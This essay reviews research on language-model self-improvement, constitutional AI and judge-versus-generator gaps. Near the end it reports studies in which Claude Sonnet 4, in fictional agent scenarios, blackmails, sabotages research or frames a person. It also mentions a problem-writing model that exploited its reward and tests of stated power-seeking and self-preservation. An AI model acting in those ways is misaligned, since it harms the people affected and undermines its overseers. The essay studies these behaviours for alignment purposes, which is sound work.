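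The 2022 version of constitutional AI could not compound gains over repeated rounds, because the preference model stayed fixed and the procedure ran once. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that the quality of a fixed scorer limits what the policy can learn. They propose using one network as both policy and judge, so that training updates both.

This view is compatible with the data processing inequality as long as the gains eventually end. For it to hold, a model must have more unused information than one round can bring out, and each round must make some of the rest easier to reach. Unlimited gains would need information from outside, which optimistic accounts often allow. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which each round amplifies the results of the last, but its definition of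 self-improvement permits teacher models and verifiers as long as no person has to intervene. A system that meets this definition can therefore still receive information from outside.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pre-trained model made by Meta, and two small datasets based on human work. One contained 3,200 requests with good answers written by people. The other contained 1,630 example judgements of answers, each with a justification and a score out of five. A model wrote these judgements, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Training on both datasets produced the model they call iteration 1.

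They then ran the following procedure twice:

1. A separate chat model, which never changes, writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, using a rubric with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers average the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate preference model.

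The first run used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. The second run used the model produced by the first as its judge.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
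| Factual questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

These models are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the design. The second row of the table matters most for the optimistic view because the judge improved even though the new training data contained no examples of judging, as one would expect if judging benefits from general skill at following instructions. But the improvement was small. A model trained only on the 3,200 requests and answers agreed with people 65.1% of the time. Adding the judging examples, which researchers had filtered using people's rankings, raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, while two rounds of self-training added another 3.

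The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 judged the answers, language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, and the answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and later iterations did better in that comparison too. The gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and scores on school mathematics and factual questions fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, as sharpening theory would predict.

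The training also relied on outside inputs. Besides the human data and the fixed source of requests, the researchers used Claude 2, a model from another company, to decide when to stop training in each round. They expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings but did not say how soon.

### Training the judge on its own judgements

Self-rewarding may level off because it does not train the judge directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tests this explanation by adding a third role, the meta-judge. The model writes 11 judgements of the same answer, compares them in pairs, and picks the more accurate one in each pair. It then trains on its best and worst judgements as well as its best and worst answers.

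The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller chat model. They trained it on the judging examples from the earlier study, then ran four rounds with 5,000 requests each. To keep answers from getting longer, they chose the shortest of the answers near the top score and rejected the longest of those near the bottom. The win rate, now adjusted for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. About 2.5 points of that gain came from training on the judging examples, before any self-training.

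A comparison run of the same four rounds without training the judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not require the meta-judge. The two versions were less than a point apart after three rounds, and almost all of the final gap appeared in the fourth. On a set of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

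It is also unclear how much the meta-judge improved the judge. In one test, each version picked its favourite and least favourite of seven answers, and the researchers checked the choice with GPT-4. After four rounds, the version with judge training agreed with GPT-4 in 64.5% of cases, and the version without it in 64.4%. On 170 other pairs, the figures were 57.4% and 53.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the rise did not last.

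The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. After one round, the meta-judge chose whichever judgement gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. It also became more likely to choose whichever judgement it read first. After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. The policy kept improving for two more rounds while the judge received no further training, so those later gains are not evidence that the policy and judge were improving each other.

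### A guarantee for repeated rounds

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why repeated rounds could succeed where one fails. They measure how spread out a model's answers are with a "policy condition number", κ_t, which is the coverage number from sharpening theory, recalculated after each round t. It is the average number of samples needed to see the model's most probable answer once. If a model gives that answer half the time on every prompt, κ is 2, and if it does so 1% of the time, κ is 100. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt.

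Their first theorem concerns a single round that uses n samples. The round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its favourite answer no more than half the time. For the hardest problems, whatever the method, the share of failures is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is again the number of models that training could produce. Suppose κ_0 is 100 and log|Π| is 20. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the failure rate is about 32% with 20,000 samples and about 3% with two million. Long answers make κ_0 very large, because even the most probable one is rare.

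The second theorem covers T rounds with n samples each. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer with probability 1 − δ or less is at most of the order

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The margin γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the model's most likely answer and the next most likely, and c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer on any prompt in any round. The starting model's κ_0 appears only in B_T, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that early rounds make the model consistent with itself, and that it then learns efficiently even if the starting model was poor.

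The theorem supports this conclusion much less than it seems to. Suppose the starting model gives its most likely answer 1% of the time on every prompt and becomes more confident later, so that κ_0 is 100 and c is 0.01. With 10,000 samples per round, A and B_T both equal 10 after one round. After five rounds, B_T has fallen to about 0.08 but A is still 10, so the bound has only halved.

No example could do much better. Since c is a minimum that includes the starting model, 1/c is at least as large as κ_0, so the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays. More rounds can therefore improve the guarantee by a factor of two at most, and the theorem holds only up to constant factors anyway. A poor starting model continues to weaken the guarantee through c. Leaving the starting model out of c would make the result stronger, but it would require assuming that all later models are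 reasonably confident, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

### Growing confidence in a wrong answer

A tighter bound would still not show that the answers get better. The reward in both theorems is the model's own log probability for an answer, and success means giving the most probable answer with high confidence. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. They defend the reward as a common simplification and cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which log probability did better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks. This defence is plausible where a model's most probable answers are usually right, but the theorems do not assume that they are.

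As in sharpening theory, an ideal round with a KL penalty of β raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, so when β is 1 it squares them. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and something else 10% of the time:

| Rounds | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.68 |
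| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.03 |

By the theorem's measure the model improves every time, while the right answer all but disappears.

The same process can look like compounding in average accuracy. Suppose the model's favourite answer is right on 80% of prompts and wrong on the rest, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 as before. The right answer then starts with a probability of 0.5 on the 80% and 0.4 on the rest. Average accuracy starts at 48%, rises to 55%, 62%, 71% and 78% over four rounds, then levels off at 80%. The gains show no sign of slowing until the fifth round, although the model's favourite answers never change. The self-rewarding and meta-rewarding experiments ran for two and four rounds of self-training, so their steady gains do not show whether the judge was raising the limit on accuracy or the policy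 was approaching a fixed limit.

In this ideal case, a single round can achieve anything that repeated rounds can. Four rounds with β at 1 raise the original probabilities to the 16th power, and so does one round with β at 1/15. In practice repetition can still help, because the model gives its most likely answer more often after each round, so later samples are more likely to include it.

The second theorem also requires the penalty β to be much smaller than 1, on the order of 1/√n. With 10,000 samples, β would be about 0.01. One ideal round would then turn the wrong answer's lead of 5 to 4 into about 6 billion to 1.

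### When the gains stop

In most longer experiments, the gains have reversed. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports on six methods in which a model repeatedly writes mathematics problems, answers them and trains on the results. Each method ran for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model. Accuracy peaked between rounds 4 and 9, then fell 4 to 14 points by round 15. With one of the methods, accuracy also rose and fell on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and on programming tasks instead of mathematics.

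The paper proposes a measure that warns of the decline without using any correct answers. After each round, the researchers fit a very small language model to that round's questions and answers, D_{t−1}. They then use it to score both that text and the next round's text, D_t. The learnable information gain is

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

where ℓ̄ is the average penalty per token (a word or part of a word) for failing to predict the text. If the small model has a penalty of 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. If the new text follows the same patterns as the old, the gain is zero. When the small model fits the old text perfectly and p_t is the distribution of texts in round t, the gain equals

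$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

The last two terms are the change in entropy per token, so the gain can be negative when a loop's output is becoming less varied.

The name is a little misleading, since C_t measures novelty and would be high even for a round of new but meaningless output. It is not the mutual information I(X;Z), and a positive value does not mean that the loop has learned anything about which answers are right. C_t is useful as a warning. The paper describes three phases of training, in which accuracy rises while C_t is positive, levels off as C_t approaches zero, and declines if training continues after that.

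In the simplest of the six loops, C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked:

| Round | Accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The last two columns show the model's range narrowing. In the worked example, sharpening concentrates probability on the most likely answer but never changes which answer that is. A real model also loses solutions it used to find, and by round 15 all eight of its attempts failed on nearly half of the problems.

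C_t is useful for deciding when to stop. In all six loops, it fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.2% for the best round of each run. The paper's mathematical explanation for why the gain shrinks is weaker, because it assumes that successive rounds change the data less and less.

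These experiments do not cleanly test a closed loop, because the simplest method checked its answers against the true ones. Its performance still fell the most of the six, so reliable labels evidently do not protect a model that keeps training on an increasingly narrow set of its own solutions. The size of the early gains is also uncertain. The paper elsewhere reports a score of 68% for the untrained model on problems from the same collection, far above all six peaks, so the tests must have differed in some way.

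*When Updating Stops Being Learning* also reviews recent work on the problem. In 2026, Bailey and colleagues traced a plateau in long runs to a problem-writing model that had learned to exploit its reward. That same year, Pu and colleagues found that the rule for admitting new problems into training affected stability more than the reward design did. Lin found that accuracy rose and then collapsed in training on code, and that stopping early recovered only part of the loss. So a loop can fail because of the questions it trains on, even if its judge is sound. In constitutional AI, the equivalent of these questions is the supply of prompts, some of which people wrote in 2022.

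In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report that a loop improved a model's mathematical reasoning with no external supervision and no general loss of ability. The model wrote its own mathematics questions, removed near-duplicates and answered the rest by majority vote. However, majority voting is a standard way to sharpen a model, so the result fits the ceiling view as well as it fits compounding.

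### A judge that applies principles

Defenders of compounding have a good reply to the worked example. A constitutional judge evaluates an answer by whether it meets a principle, not by how likely the model was to write it, and these criteria can easily favour different answers. An assistant trained only to be helpful may be more likely to explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi than to refuse, and still choose the refusal when asked which answer is less harmful.

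Suppose a judge scores the right answer one point above the others. With β at 1, each round multiplies that answer's probability by about 2.72 and then rescales. The first round raises it from 40% to 64%, above the wrong answer, and a second round with the same scores raises it to 83%. But if the judge scores the wrong answer one point higher instead, the first round raises that answer from 50% to 73%, a larger increase than squaring would produce.

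Yuan and colleagues' preliminary tests support the claim that the principles given to a judge can make it much better or much worse without further training. With the rubric that awards points one at a time, a model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. The same model agreed on only 26.6% with another five-point rubric, which described levels of quality as multiple-choice options.

Fu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to this reply, though, because their proof depends on using log probability as the reward. The reply also explains only why one round might work. Repeating a round with the same scores is again equivalent to lowering the penalty in a single round. Gains can compound only if the retrained judge gets more comparisons right than the old one did.

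Repeated rounds could compound through practice. For example, a judge might at first need several steps of reasoning to see the hint in the refusal that ends by mentioning that many people never change their router's password. After training on such conclusions, it might notice the hint at once and use the same amount of reasoning to catch something subtler. This would make more of the model's information accessible without adding any, so the limit set by pre-training would remain. The three-point improvement in Yuan and colleagues' judge is weak evidence for such an effect, but their rubric rewarded useful, well-written answers, and they left safety tests to later work.

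## Whether a written constitution is itself outside supervision

The closed-loop inequality applies only if nothing outside the model brings information into training. People wrote the 2022 principles, and training did not change them, but whether a constitution brings in such information depends on what the text adds to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing about ethics.

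### Human inputs to the 2022 method

Bai and colleagues describe the principles, together with a few worked examples, as the only human supervision in their method. That is true of judgements about harm, but people contributed much more to the procedure as a whole:

| Human input | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Enormous | Gave the models language and most of what they knew about ethics |
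| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | Trained the preference model |
| Ordinary requests | 135,296 | Kept the revision-trained model useful |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | Served as training prompts and as patterns for 140,335 more |
| Principles | 16 for revision, 16 for comparison | Guided the critiques, revisions and verdicts |
| Worked examples | A few per task | Showed what a critique, revision or verdict looks like |
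| Decisions about training | No count possible | Set the wording, the limits on labels and the stopping point |

The last row is easy to overlook because it involves no labelling. When over-trained models began to scold users, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage it. They tried limiting the reasoning judge's probabilities to between 20% and 80%, then settled on 40% to 60% because the results were better. They describe their choice of principles as ad hoc and iterative. In each case people changed the training after seeing how the models behaved, which is an external signal even without labels. Deciding when to stop also requires someone to notice that the answers are getting worse while the preference model's scores are still high.

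So the 2022 procedure relied on outside supervision. It is harder to say whether it would still do so if a developer automated everything except the principles.

### How Anthropic uses its current constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The blogger Willison puts its length at over 35,000 tokens in *Claude’s new constitution*. The previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains priorities and the reasons for them. Anthropic argues that a model can judge unfamiliar situations well only if it understands why its developers want certain behaviour.

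Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes much of the training material: documents that teach the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Later versions of Claude can train on all of these. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence in more detail. Anthropic first trains the model on synthetic documents that resemble ordinary pre-training text, then fine-tunes it on good answers to difficult questions, and finally applies reinforcement learning in varied simulated tasks.

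*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. According to the web edition's acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text. Outside commenters, including AI researchers and a bishop, gave detailed feedback. If Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and its users disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

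Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of training that uses constitutional material or say how many human comparisons remain. The acknowledgements don't identify which passages Claude drafted or how much of its wording survived. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was still standard chat-based RLHF data. Claude's behaviour therefore cannot show what a constitution would achieve by itself.

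### A fixed text that the model has to apply

Li and colleagues class constitutions as outside references, alongside teacher models and fixed evaluators. They allow a reference to be less strict than a proof checker, but it must not change freely along with the model. A written constitution easily meets this requirement because its text stays the same across rounds.

The main objection is that training uses a model's verdicts based on the constitution, not the text itself. For example, a principle against harmful answers does not specify whether it is harmful to mention that many people never change their router's password. The verdict depends on the judge model's parameters, so the same words can produce different verdicts if those parameters change. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the related point that a model's interpretation of general principles comes from its training data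 and may favour perspectives that are better represented there. This bias can be hard to detect before people start using the model.

Information theory allows for both positions. Call the text C, and suppose that the policy and the judge both start from the parameters Z_0. Every verdict then depends only on Z_0, C and chance, so after any number of rounds

$$I(X;Z_t) \le I(X;Z_0) + I(X;C\mid Z_0)$$

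This is the earlier bound for an external signal, with the text as the signal. Its last term, the information that the text adds, appears only once, however many rounds there are. A constitution can therefore raise the bound only by a fixed amount, and once the model has absorbed the text, rereading it adds no information. Like a frozen judge, the text can still be used to restore what a poorly run round of training has damaged.

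Models absorb such texts. Willison recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values that was not in its instructions, and that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. But reciting a text is easier than applying it, and Kutasov and colleagues consider it a key risk of their method that a model will memorise a text without internalising it.

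The size of the last term depends on the target, X. If X is how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, the text may supply a lot. A model could hardly have learned from pre-training data from before 2022 whether the company wanted refusals to come with explanations. If X is what is right, the text helps only where its writers know something about ethics that the model does not. The helpful assistant of 2022 could already explain what was wrong with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, so it probably learned little about ethics from a principle against illegal advice. The principle mainly specified which of its existing opinions the assistant should act on.

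Kutasov and colleagues seem to have the first target in mind when they call the constitution "new knowledge". They compared training on documents about Claude's intended character with training on the same material rewritten as conversations. Training on the documents gave better results on tests of factual recall, but the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about behaviour.

### An estimate in bits

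Bai and colleagues remark that their principles involve so few bits of information that it is worth studying those bits carefully. Their examples allow a rough estimate of the number. One comparison principle has 143 characters, and one pair of critique and revision instructions has 263. If the others are about as long, the 16 comparison principles and 16 instruction pairs total about 6,500 characters. English text carries roughly one bit per character for a reader who is good at predicting it, which gives about 6,500 bits. This is probably too high, since many of the principles resemble one another and a language model could guess much of the wording.

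A human comparison of two answers carries at most one bit of information, and real labels carry far less. If people had labelled the 182,831 pairs that the AI judge labelled, the maximum would have been 182,831 bits, about 28 times as much as the principles contain. In the earlier study of human feedback, however, labels matched the researchers' judgement only 63% of the time. A label with that accuracy provides about 0.05 bits about the researchers' judgement, so the whole set would have provided at most about 9,000 bits. On these assumptions, the principles contain about 70% as much information as the labels they replaced could have provided.

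Neither number measures usefulness. A record of 6,500 coin tosses also contains 6,500 bits, but it would teach a model nothing about harm. Whether to explain a refusal takes only one bit to specify, yet it affects the answer to almost every harmful prompt. Li and colleagues similarly explain that broad signals teach efficiently because a rule that accepts every suitable answer constrains behaviour across many cases, while a single model answer covers only one.

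A phrase such as "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" also depends on what the reader already knows. It can convey detailed guidance in a few words, but only to a reader who already knows how such a person behaves.

### General and specific principles

To test how little text would be enough, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared two constitutions in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using models with 175 billion parameters. The first had four principles for each of five traits: a stated desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity. The second gave only general guidance, roughly "do what's best for humanity."

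For the first constitution, a language model wrote questions meant to bring out each trait, and a partly trained helpful assistant answered each question twice. The researchers chose this assistant because its answers were more varied, so each pair was more likely to differ meaningfully. They then trained a preference model on a judge's verdicts, as in 2022, and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of nine sets. One question was whether the assistant would say that it should shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals.

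The preference model trained on the general constitution did slightly worse at discouraging these traits than the one trained on the specific principles. But it was better at detecting ordinary harmfulness than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also used the general-constitution model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found this assistant almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on a constitution about harm, and it was much less likely to state a desire for power. Small models could not recognise many of the traits, and the ability appeared rather suddenly as models grew.

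An instruction to do what is best for humanity does not specify whether an AI system should copy itself. The judge must have supplied that view, as the objection to Li and colleagues would suggest. The instruction was also not the only influence on the assistant, which still learned helpfulness from human comparisons.

Kundu and colleagues found that more detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. They also acknowledged that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model, which is a significant drawback. A developer with an unusual preference has to write it down, since a model is unlikely to infer it from a general appeal to human welfare.

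### Later tests of wording

Researchers have been slower to check whether models follow the principles they are trained on. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet studied how closely a constitutional model follows any specific principle. The best recent evidence on how a constitution's wording affects a model comes from Kutasov and colleagues.

The researchers used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take that option lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. With the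 best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, so the further improvement seems to have come from the reasons it gave.

In another, more efficient dataset, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers, then rewrote each one with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Training on three million tokens of this material reduced the rate of misconduct to about 1%, although the conversations looked nothing like the test. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

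This comes close to a model improving itself with the help of a text, since Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers and then learned from them. But the drop from 19% to 1% does not isolate the effect of the constitution. Leaving out the rewriting step also removes a second attempt at the answer, and the model had already been told to follow the constitution in its first attempt. A cleaner test would compare rewriting with the constitution to rewriting with a plain request to improve the answer.

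The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets and kept those that did well on tests designed by people. They describe this as one of the most important parts of the work. Each choice brings in information from outside the model, much as the 2022 adjustments did.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They think that without suitable safety training, the model treats a blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AI characters do in fiction. Their explanation is supported by the fact that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the documents worked mostly by changing which character the model tends to play. The model could already write both well-behaved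 and misbehaving AI characters, so the outside contribution was the choice between them.

### Constitutions that models write

A developer could let the model write the principles itself. If the model works only from its own parameters, the text contains no information the model lacks, and the last term of the inequality is zero. Writing the principles down might still help the model apply them consistently, but it would not raise the ceiling.

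Li and colleagues describe something similar in their own unpublished work. They trained a judge to decide whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to check them against, and they repeatedly trained it on its own earlier output. The judge accepted fewer answers each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same. Its criticisms looked plausible each time, so nothing inside the loop revealed the problem. This is only one briefly reported case, but it shows that a standard a model infers for itself can change while the task stays the same.

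Anthropic's use of Claude as a drafter is different because people choose what to keep. An editor who picks one of eight drafts adds up to three bits of information, and one who rewrites a paragraph can add many more. In inverse constitutional AI, which *C3AI* credits to Findeis and colleagues, researchers start with existing preference data and work backwards to principles that would explain it. If people supplied the preferences, the resulting text can also contain information that the model lacked, even if a model wrote every word.

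Claude's comments on drafts are harder to interpret. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse the constitution after reflection, wants to hear about any disagreement, and suggests that the model being trained may eventually contribute to the text. But a model trained on one version of a document will probably approve of much of the next, so its approval is weak evidence that either version is right. An objection that persists after such training is more informative, because the training encouraged agreement.

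### Extension, evidence and authority

So far the argument has treated people as sources of information. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles people might have when they compare a model's answers. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it matches some independent standard.

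These roles call for different people and questions. For extension, a company would hire annotators who are likely to agree with it, ask them which answer best fits its policy, and overrule them whenever it thinks they are wrong. For evidence, it might hire experts and ask whether a statement is true, or poll ordinary people about what most others would find offensive. For authority, it would need a representative group and would ask whether the system should be able to give the answer at all. Disagreement within that group would be a normal part of reaching a decision, whereas under extension it is mostly noise.

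Coyne writes about human annotators, but an AI judge can be assessed in the same way. A constitution suits extension well because the designers write down what they want, the model applies it, and the designers check some of the verdicts against their own. An AI judge could also provide evidence, and it may know more than a crowdworker about many subjects, though not about attitudes that have changed since its training data ended.

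On Coyne's account, annotators plausibly acquire authority if they represent the population and the designers agree to be bound by them. Accurate prediction meets neither condition. Suppose 52% of a community would let an assistant give frank advice about using drugs more safely, and a model predicts this figure exactly. The prediction does not settle whether the assistant may give that advice, just as an accurate exit poll does not elect anyone. The community might also change its mind while debating the question, in which case there is no decision to predict until people have made it.

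The Collective Constitutional AI project gave the public some say over the constitution's text. Researchers asked people to propose rules for AI behaviour and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. This gave the public more authority than they have over a constitution that a company writes, but the researchers grouped and reworded the chosen rules by hand and still used a model to determine how they applied to each answer. Anthropic's present arrangement gives outsiders less power, since their comments inform a text that the company controls. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop such principles.

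Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a suitable role for each. In the drugs example, a model could check what the assistant says about dosages, and a representative panel could decide whether the assistant should discuss them.

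## Whether a model judges better than it answers

Letting a model check an assistant's claims about drug dosages makes sense only if the model checks dosages better than it states them. All accounts of gains from self-training rest on a condition like this. If the judge has no information that the policy isn't already using, its verdicts cannot improve the policy's answers. Young's hypothesis and sharpening theory both explain why a judge might have more information than the policy uses, but neither gives the size of the difference on a particular task, so researchers have tried to measure it.

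### What an imperfect judge can add

Suppose a policy answers each question in a set correctly 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones pass. The accepted answers are therefore 75% right, and a policy that learns to reproduce them improves from 60% to 75%. If p is the policy's accuracy, and the judge accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, the new accuracy is

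$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

This is higher than p whenever a is larger than b, so even a poor judge can help. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate adds nothing.

The result of a second round depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. If its errors are independent of those in the first round, it accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, and accuracy rises to about 86%. If it gives every answer the same verdict as before, all 100 pass again and accuracy stays at 75%.

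Reducing errors that vary from one verdict to the next doesn't require a second round of training. Keeping only the answers that the judge accepts twice in a row gives the same 86%, because a single verdict is a noisy measure of what the judge can already tell. But asking again doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Real judges presumably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a fifth of the wrong answers have a fault the judge never detects, so it always accepts them, and it accepts each of the others a quarter of the time. It still accepts 40% of wrong answers overall. Its errors on right answers are fresh, as in the first case.

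| Rounds of filtering | All errors fresh | Same verdicts every time | Some wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 75% | 79% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% | 78% |
| 5 | 98% | 75% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 75% | 45% |

In the last column, accuracy peaks after two rounds and then falls, because every round can reject right answers but never the wrong answers that the judge cannot detect. Repeated filtering favours the answers the judge accepts most reliably, which may not be the right ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to layers of safety measures. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide.

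### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this gain the central quantity in their study of self-improvement. They call it the generation-verification gap. For a policy f and a judge g, it is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

J(f) is the average quality of policy f's answers by the true standard, such as the share that are correct. The function w turns judge g's score for an answer, û_g, into a weight, for instance 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The policy f[w(û_g)] is the result of multiplying each answer's probability under f by its weight and rescaling. In the first example, the gap is 75 − 60, or 15 percentage points. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Weights that grow exponentially with the score correspond to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the definition covers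 the second stage of constitutional AI as well as simple filtering.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. Here it is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. A policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle, so the plain gap would understate how well it judges.

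The definition separates the judge's contribution from the effect of the training that follows. Two of the models Song and colleagues trained did better than their own filtered answers because they had learned to put the answer in the format the test required. Comparing scores before and after training would have counted this gain as self-improvement.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposed measuring how well aligned a model is by studying the gaps between how well it generates answers, discriminates between them and criticises them. Constitutional AI relies on all three abilities, and a model could easily be good at one and poor at another.

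### Mathematics, trivia and sudoku

Song and colleagues measured the gap in pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, which are now several generations old. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them. In the multiple-choice method, the model scored each answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". In another method, it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict or a score out of ten. The researchers also ran knockout tournaments between answers.

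On two sets of math problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with almost any method, even though they solved some of the problems. Among the larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute, at least when the judge reasoned and gave a score. The plain gap showed no such trend. When the researchers paired different models, a larger judge widened the gap and a larger policy narrowed it, because a stronger policy's errors are harder to spot.

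Models showed almost no gap between judging and answering on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model cannot recognise a correct answer if it never learned the fact.

The results were different for Sudoku. Solving a large grid can require an enormous search, while checking a finished one only requires checking its rows, columns and boxes. On small four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and filtering raised this to 26%. But the 7-billion-parameter model solved 2% and did not improve with filtering, because it couldn't reliably check the solutions. So a given model may be unable to check a task even if checking it is easy in principle. The same caution applies to the claim that recognising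 a harmful answer is easier than avoiding one.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. With the multiple-choice judge, it took only one round, which fits the example of repeated errors. A multiple-choice judge's score is a single probability, so it tends to score the same answer the same way each time, whereas a judge that reasons in writing can reason differently on each attempt. Over the rounds, the models also became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, perhaps because the judges rejected correct but unusual answers.

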